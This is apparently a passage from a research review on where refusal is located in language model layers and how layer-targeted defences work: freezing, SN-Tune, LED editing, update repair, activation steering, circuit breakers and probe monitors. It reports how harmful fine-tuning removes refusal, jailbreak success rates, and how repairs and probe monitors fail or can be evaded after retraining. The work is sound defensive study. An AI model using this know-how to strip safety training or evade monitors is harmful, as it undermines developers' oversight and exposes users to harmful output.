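Several results in the table only seem to conflict. The toxic-layer methods and patching at the last token favour late layers regardless of how the model computes whether to refuse, so their results don't contradict a refusal direction from layer 12. The result for the head in layer 2 is also compatible with the transplant results, because refusal can depend on a head that safety training hardly changed.

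The two importance scores in Llama-3.1-8B can also both be right, because zeroing the rows that either score picks makes the model refuse more. There may be no single correct set for the methods to find. Eswar and colleagues say they test whether a set of rows is sufficient and do not claim that it is necessary or unique.

Layer removal and the angle analysis may also fit together as two stages of one process, though this remains untested.

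Other disagreements are about facts. Li and colleagues applied the published rescaling method to Llama-2-7B but did not find the published upper edge. Both groups asked the same question about the same model, so at least one set of results doesn't describe a stable property of that model.

The results for layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B are also unexplained. Ablation had its strongest effect there in one version of the model, but patching had its weakest effect there in two other versions. Running both tests on the same versions would narrow down the cause. It is also unclear whether the early layers do anything specific to refusal or are needed for understanding in general.

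The Qwen and Llama transplants also differ in which half of the network transfers more refusal. Trying several kinds of safety training on both base models would help show whether the training causes this difference.

### Studies that ran several methods

No published study seems to have run steering, patching, layer removal, transplantation and importance scoring on one model with one set of prompts. Li and colleagues did run four methods on one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, but they compared each method's results only with other results from the same method. They propose that a safety region should affect safety behaviour, leave other abilities intact and stay the same when the prompts change. Agreement between methods would be a natural fourth requirement.

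Smaller comparisons give mixed results. In Llama-3.2-3B, Habibi and colleagues found that prompts separated best at layer 7 but steering worked best at layer 10. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports much closer agreement in Llama-3.2-1B, where separation and the effect of steering correlated at 0.945 across layers. Both quantities rise with depth in that model, so almost anything else that rises with depth would correlate with them too. The paper checked the text of the answers only at its recommended layer, 13 of 16, and at layer 0, so the check can't show that layer 13 is better than its neighbours.

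*Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests the same models in three ways, using angles, rescaled activations and steering. Its angle test improves on the one in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* by also comparing unsafe prompts with one another, so a wide spread among unsafe prompts can't be mistaken for a gap between safe and unsafe prompts. But the paper uses the angles to choose candidate regions for the other two tests. If those tests covered only the chosen regions, they could confirm the choice without showing that other layers would have failed.

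### A test of all the methods at once

A proper comparison would involve training two copies of the same base model, one on helpfulness data and the other on the same data plus refusals. The weight difference between the copies would mostly reflect refusal. Repeating this with several random seeds and training methods would show how much the layers vary even when the method of finding them stays the same.

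Every method would use the same system prompt, chat template and prompts, with one set of prompts for choosing directions or weights and another for measuring effects. Each experiment would give separate results for plain requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound alarming, using both the log-odds of refusal and a judge's labels for complete answers.

Each method would score every layer instead of picking out a band, with no layers excluded in advance. Researchers could then correlate the scores of any two methods across layers. An ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence for agreement, because it would treat 32 layers as 32 independent measurements even though neighbouring layers have similar scores. A simple remedy is to shift one method's scores along the layers, wrapping around at the end, and count how often the shifted scores agree with the other method's as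 well as the original scores do. With 32 layers, this can't give a probability below 1/32, so the test needs several models.

The same experiment should include a behaviour unrelated to harm, such as answering in French. If two methods agree just as well on which layers matter for French, their agreement on refusal may reflect the network's general structure rather than anything specific to refusal. Researchers should also run interventions at several strengths and compare layers at strengths that damage ordinary text equally.

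To detect redundancy, they would have to ablate layers in pairs. Let $\Delta_A$ be the fall in refusal after removing layer A, $\Delta_B$ the fall after removing B, and $\Delta_{AB}$ the fall after removing both. The interaction is

$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

In the example with plain requests, counting the model as refusing (1) or not (0) gives an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 at a threshold of 1.5 and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 at a threshold of 3. Measuring the units of refusal gives 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 at both thresholds, which is correct, because the layers' effects add up. A 32-layer model has only 496 pairs of layers, so testing them all is practical if each test needs just the first token of the answer.

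Each study would also have to state what it puts in place of a layer it removes. The replacement might be zero, the layer's average output over harmless prompts, or the output of the same layer in the base model, and each choice tests a different claim about the layer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many disagreements between attribution methods to unstated choices of this kind and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

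Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the methods had found the right layers, so some of the models should have refusal trained into a few known layers. The tests on these models should cover both adding and removing refusal, because a method may detect one better than the other. Xie and Al-Moubayed made known changes to sentences and checked whether importance scores identified the affected features. The scores did well when the researchers inserted emotional wording (AUROC 0.792) but were close to chance when they deleted it (0.520).

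## Defences that target chosen layers

A developer can judge a defence by whether it keeps the model refusing, even if the methods disagree about which layers matter. Each kind of defence still assumes something about where refusal is located.

Freezing chosen layers while the rest of the model learns a new task preserves refusal only if training the other layers can't undo it. Strengthening or repairing chosen layers requires only that changing them can make the model refuse more. Monitoring depends on a layer's activations still revealing harm after someone has retrained the model or disguised the request.

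### What freezing keeps fixed

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposes safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), which sets the gradients of the paper's safety layers to zero during fine-tuning so that their weights don't change. Only someone who controls the training can apply it, such as a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can still train every layer.

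Freezing a layer also fixes the function it computes, but its output can still change. If training changes an earlier layer, the frozen layer receives a different input and may no longer respond to harm. A later layer can also counteract what the frozen layer adds. Suppose the frozen layers add 4 units of refusal on a harmful prompt and the model refuses above 1.5. If a later layer learns to add −3 on such prompts, the total is 1 and the model answers, even though the frozen layers still add 4.

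### The published bands and harmful examples

The original tests of SPPFT used ordinary instructions and backdoor data, which teaches a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger. Lee and colleagues say the method largely preserves refusal, whereas full fine-tuning destroys it. They then tested the published bands of layers on the same four chat models with 100 harmful examples. As a control, they froze an equally wide band higher in the model. The table gives the share of harmful prompts refused, as a range over three training runs.

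| Chat model | Published band | Before training | Nothing frozen | Published band frozen | Higher band frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6–12 | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6–14 | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| Gemma-2B | 6–11 | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Freezing the published band helped a little in Gemma, but the higher band did better in one of the three runs. In Llama-2, the higher band did slightly better overall. These results don't contradict the original ones, because the training data was different, but they show that the band's position gives almost no protection against this amount of harmful data.

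### Freezing two thirds of the weights

An earlier test froze individual weights instead of layers. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* ranked the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat by their importance for refusal. It then froze the top ones and trained the rest on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers. The table shows the share of harmful prompts the model failed to refuse after this training, using a list of refusal phrases to identify refusals.

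| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing more weights preserved more refusal with 10 fine-tuning examples, but hardly helped with 50 or 100. The evaluation used 100 prompts, so the drop from 94% to 89% could be due to chance. The paper suggests that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism, which would be easy to do if that mechanism uses few weights.

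This is harder to reconcile with the original SPPFT results, because both studies include training on ordinary instructions. The number of frozen parameters can't explain the difference on its own, because the SPPFT bands cover only 16% to 33% of a model's layers, while freezing 67% failed here.

How the frozen weights are arranged may matter more. The importance ranking picks the top weights within each row of each matrix, so every layer keeps some trainable weights, including the layers that SPPFT would freeze completely. A third of a 7-billion-parameter model is still about two billion weights, enough for the model to learn to answer differently. The two studies may also have trained their models with different intensity. Training on the same data with the same number of weights frozen, once as whole layers and once scattered through the network, would separate these explanations.

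The table also has no row for freezing randomly chosen weights. Freezing two thirds of any network should slow its learning, so the improvement at 10 examples might have little to do with which weights the researchers chose.

### Small amounts of harmful data

Lee and colleagues did make such a comparison. In each model, they froze every layer up to the depth at which patching had restored refusal, and compared the result with that of freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network. The position of the frozen layers made a difference at small amounts of harmful data. The table again gives the share of harmful prompts refused, and layers count from 0.

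| Chat model | Early layers frozen | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Early layers frozen | Same number of late layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

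The Llama result is the best evidence so far that a freezing defence can depend on which layers are frozen. In Yi, the two sets of frozen layers share 32 of their 40 layers, so the comparison is weak evidence about position. The sixth model, OLMo-2-13B, kept refusing after 5 or 10 examples with nothing frozen. Even in Llama, the experiment only compares the first half of the network with the second, so it doesn't show that layer 17 is a better boundary than layer 12 or 22.

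A company that offers fine-tuning is more likely to receive useful data with a few harmful examples mixed in. When 5 of 100 training examples were harmful, Llama still refused 74–92% of harmful prompts if its early layers were frozen, compared with at most 10% if nothing was frozen and at most 6% if the late layers were frozen. Llama also learned its task almost as well with its early layers frozen as with nothing frozen. Its loss on new examples fell from 1.94 before training to 1.52–1.56 with the early layers frozen and 1.44–1.53 with nothing frozen. With 15 harmful examples in the mixture, however, the model with frozen early layers refused only 8–14% of harmful prompts. Freezing the early layers therefore works against a low level of accidental contamination, but a customer who chooses the mixture can include more harmful examples.

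### Training moves to the layers left free

Freezing the early layers no longer helped preserve refusal after training on 100 harmful examples. In the Llama model trained with no layers frozen, patching in the original activations at layer 15 brought refusal back. When layers 0 to 17 were frozen during training, patching had little effect before layer 27 or 28, because the later layers had learned to suppress refusal themselves. In the other models, refusal also returned above the frozen layers, but usually by only two to four layers.

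Freezing only layers 0 to 5 left the depth in Llama at 15, so training doesn't simply change the layers just above the frozen ones. Its changes seem to occur mostly at a particular depth, as long as that depth isn't frozen.

In some models, freezing most of the parameters does little to preserve refusal. Llama almost completely stopped refusing harmful prompts even when only its last layer was trainable, while OLMo-2-13B still refused 90–96% of them. Training only the first four layers reduced refusal to 0–32% in all six models, which is a problem for any defence that freezes only a band of middle layers.

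These refusal counts make freezing look worse than it is. With the early layers frozen, 30% of answers across the six models contained no refusal phrase but were still rated safe by Llama-Guard, compared with 7% without freezing. Two thirds of those answers included a legal or ethical warning. In OLMo-2-13B, freezing reduced unsafe answers from 89–95% to 23–63%. The benefit was much smaller in Llama, where 89–92% of answers were still unsafe.

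### Training only the safety neurons

Knowing where safety behaviour is located can also help developers strengthen a model before anyone attacks it. In their study of safety neurons, Zhao and colleagues propose SN-Tune, which trains only those neurons on 50 examples of refusals. Across plain harmful requests and three methods for generating jailbreaks, the average share of successful attacks fell from 65.5% to 2.0% in Llama-3-8B and from 70.8% to 4.5% in Mistral-7B. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning did not fall.

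The main comparisons are with the untrained models and another defence, not with the same training applied to random neurons, so they don't show how much of the benefit depends on finding the right neurons. SN-Tune also reduced the attack success rate on the Llama-2-7B base model from 98.8% to 5.3%, although that model had almost no refusal behaviour to locate. The selected neurons may therefore simply be a convenient place to teach refusal, even if they weren't already part of a refusal mechanism.

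The tests of knowledge and reasoning also can't rule out over-refusal, as the steering results of Canesse and colleagues showed.

A variant called RSN-Tune is meant to preserve refusal through later training on other tasks. It trains only the safety neurons that don't overlap with the neurons needed for general abilities, since later training is more likely to change the shared ones. After training on maths problems, the share of harmful answers was 26.0% instead of 41.0% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 41.0% instead of 79.0% in Mistral-7B. This is an improvement, but many harmful answers remain. It may also be hard to choose the neurons reliably, because Li and colleagues found that most of the neurons selected with every set of harmful prompts were important for harmless prompts too.

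### Editing early and middle layers

Layer-specific Editing (LED), the defence that Zhao and colleagues built on their pruning study, combines two sets of layers. It changes the weights of the early safety layers and some middle layers, but sets its target at the "toxic" layers near the output. It trains the edited layers to make a safe answer likely when read directly from the activation $h_t$ of each toxic layer $t$:

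$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} = -\log P(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid X_{\text{harm}}, h_t)$$

In Mistral-7B, LED reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests from 64.8% to 0%. It also reduced the success rates of five kinds of jailbreak from 85–100% to 8.1–13.4%. In Llama-2-7B, which resisted attacks better to begin with, all the rates fell below 1%.

The researchers edited other layers of Mistral for comparison. The table shows the average success rate across the four kinds of jailbreak in that test. MT-Bench is a general test of helpfulness, scored out of 10.

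| Layers edited in Mistral-7B | Successful jailbreaks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 20.8% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 25.5% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 86.8% | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 8.6% | 6.64 |
| 2–6 and 13–15 | 11.5% | 7.08 |
| 2–6 and 26–28 | 24.4% | 6.78 |

Location matters for this edit, because layer 26 works much worse than layer 4. But layer 13 works nearly as well as layer 4, although the pruning study did not select it as a safety layer. A simpler explanation is that an edit needs enough layers between it and its target, layers 29 to 31. Changes at layer 4 or 13 can act through many layers before reaching the target, but changes at layer 26 have only a few. Editing eight middle layers and no early ones would test whether the safety layers have any special role.

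Editing layers 2–6 and 26–28 also worked slightly worse on average than editing layer 4 alone, even though the larger set includes layer 4. The outcome must therefore depend partly on how well the training goes for a given set of layers. Fine-tuning only the safety layers with LoRA gave little improvement against most jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the LoRA training had a target only at the final output, whereas LED also has targets at several late layers. If so, the training target matters at least as much as the choice of layers to edit.

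Editing only early layers gave the lowest jailbreak rate but also the lowest helpfulness score, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to over-refusal. They warn that adaptive attacks may overcome previous defences, but they tested LED with standard attacks, none designed around its choice of layers.

### Repairing a retrained model

If a provider has both the original and the retrained weights, it can subtract one from the other to get the update, then remove the part that seems to cause harm. Lee and colleagues removed the two strongest singular directions from each matrix's update. In four models, the refusal rate returned to between 76% and 100%. Removing two random directions never brought it above 26%.

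The random control is weaker than it looks, because removing the strongest directions undoes much more of the training than removing random ones, whatever the directions represent. In Llama, the two strongest directions held about two thirds of the update's energy (the sum of its squared strengths). An update in this experiment had at most 16 directions, so two random ones would hold about an eighth on average.

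The repair's success also depended on how the harmful training had been done. It recovered 99% of the original refusal rate in Llama after short training of the attention weights, but 74% when the training also changed the MLPs, and 35% when that training lasted longer. It recovered nothing against training designed with the repair in mind. A warning system based on the shape of the update flagged only 3 of the 14 cases where the repair failed, and 10 of the 11 it missed were training runs that were not designed to evade the repair.

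Lee and colleagues also tested a repair modelled on Safe LoRA, which keeps only the part of an update that lies in the subspace defined by the weight difference between the aligned and base models. Their control shrank the update to the same size as the projected one without changing its direction. After one kind of ordinary harmful training, the projection restored refusal to 80–94%, compared with 28–70% for shrinking, so the choice of subspace did help. After two kinds of training designed to defeat the other repair, the two methods worked equally well. At this setting the projection left only 8–17% of the update's size, so it may also remove what a customer wanted the model to learn.

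The same concern applies to removing the strongest directions. When Lee and colleagues mixed harmful examples with useful ones, a successful repair kept 98% of the improvement in predicting reference answers but only 28% of the improvement in the wording of answers the model wrote itself. Judged by the first figure alone, the repair would have seemed to remove almost none of the improvement.

NLSR also aims to restore refusal after fine-tuning, but it works on selected neurons. The neurons it selected in Mistral-7B varied so much between prompt sets that a successful repair using one prompt set would be poor evidence that those neurons' weights carry refusal.

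### Changing activations

A defence can change activations while the model runs and leave the weights alone. For example, if harmful training has weakened the refusal direction, the defence could add it back in a band of layers. The best version Lee and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B raised refusal to only 37%, compared with 92% in the original model. In Qwen2.5-14B, one version reached 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, up from 0% in the original model.

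Restoring a single direction may not be enough to bring back refusal. In Llama, copying the original model's whole activation at one layer restored refusal to 90–95%, but copying only the strongest single direction of the difference in activations gave between 0% and 35%. In OLMo-2-13B, one direction was nearly enough. A defence that stores one direction for one layer could therefore work well in one model and fail in another, even if the layer is equally well chosen in both.

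Circuit breakers, introduced by Zou and colleagues in 2024, train a model to interrupt harmful internal representations as they form, instead of filtering the finished answer. Zhao and colleagues compared them with SN-Tune. Circuit breakers reduced the attack success rate to 3.0% in Llama-3-8B and 10.0% in Mistral-7B, close to SN-Tune's 2.0% and 4.5%. But in three base models, 87.5% to 92.5% of attacks succeeded with circuit breakers, compared with 5.3% to 13.8% with SN-Tune.

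That large gap may partly reflect the scoring, because a keyword list would count nonsense from an interrupted answer as a successful attack. The comparison also doesn't vary the layers where the circuit breakers act, so it can't show whether their effect depends on which layers are chosen.

### Monitoring after retraining

Monitoring is easier than repair because it only requires recognising harmful requests. Lee and colleagues trained probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to the same models after harmful training. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.995 across the six models. A classifier that used only the words of the prompts scored about 0.84, so the lowest-scoring probes were no better than this baseline.

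The ranking held, but the scores had shifted. With the original cut-off, the probes classified at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 tests, where guessing would give 50%. Almost every prompt fell on the same side of the cut-off, so a monitor could stop working without any obvious fault.

Resetting the cut-off using only harmless prompts often helped. After the reset, accuracy in Llama was 81–89% at layer 9 and 72–74% at layer 24. In OLMo-2-7B, it was 96–97% and 63–70% at the same layers. This suggests that monitors work better at earlier layers after harmful training, at least in these models. But these accuracies were measured on the prompts used to train the probes. In a separate test on new prompts in Llama, the reset raised average accuracy only from 60% to 71%, with no clear gain at the earliest layer.

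None of this training was designed to hide harm from the probe, so the results don't show how well the monitor would work against someone who tried to do that. A provider that still has the original model could avoid the shift by running each prompt through that model and reading the probe there. This requires an extra pass through a network, and the monitor would classify the request without showing how the retrained model responds to it.

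*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) instead identifies safety-sensitive layers before training and uses their activations to find harmless-looking training examples that would weaken refusal. Removing those examples reduced the damage from fine-tuning. The method takes activations from an intact model, so it avoids the shifted cut-off. The choice of layers would matter only if activations from other layers, or a classifier that uses only the text, were worse at finding these examples.

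### Using a layer claim in practice

If a paper reports that ablating layer 12 stops a model from refusing, a developer can infer that refusal normally depends on information present at layer 12, and that the layer is worth including in a test of defences. But freezing layer 12 may not preserve refusal, because training can still change the layers on either side. Layer 12 is also not necessarily the best layer to edit or monitor.

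Freezing the first half of a model's layers looks worth trying for a company that offers fine-tuning and wants to protect against accidental contamination, but the tolerable amount of harmful data varies between models. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting the amount at which a defence fails along with the range where it helps. Llama's refusal rate fell from over 90% with five harmful examples to almost zero with a hundred, so a test at a single amount could suggest either that the defence works or that it fails. These experiments used models from 2024 and only one set of harmful training data, so a developer would have to measure the limit again for a current model.

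The test also needs a comparison that can show whether the choice of layers matters, such as freezing the same number of layers elsewhere or shrinking an update by the same amount. If the alternative works equally well, the developer can still use the defence but has no reason to rely on its claim about which layers matter. The test should also include harmless prompts that sound alarming and an attacker who knows which layers the defence protects.
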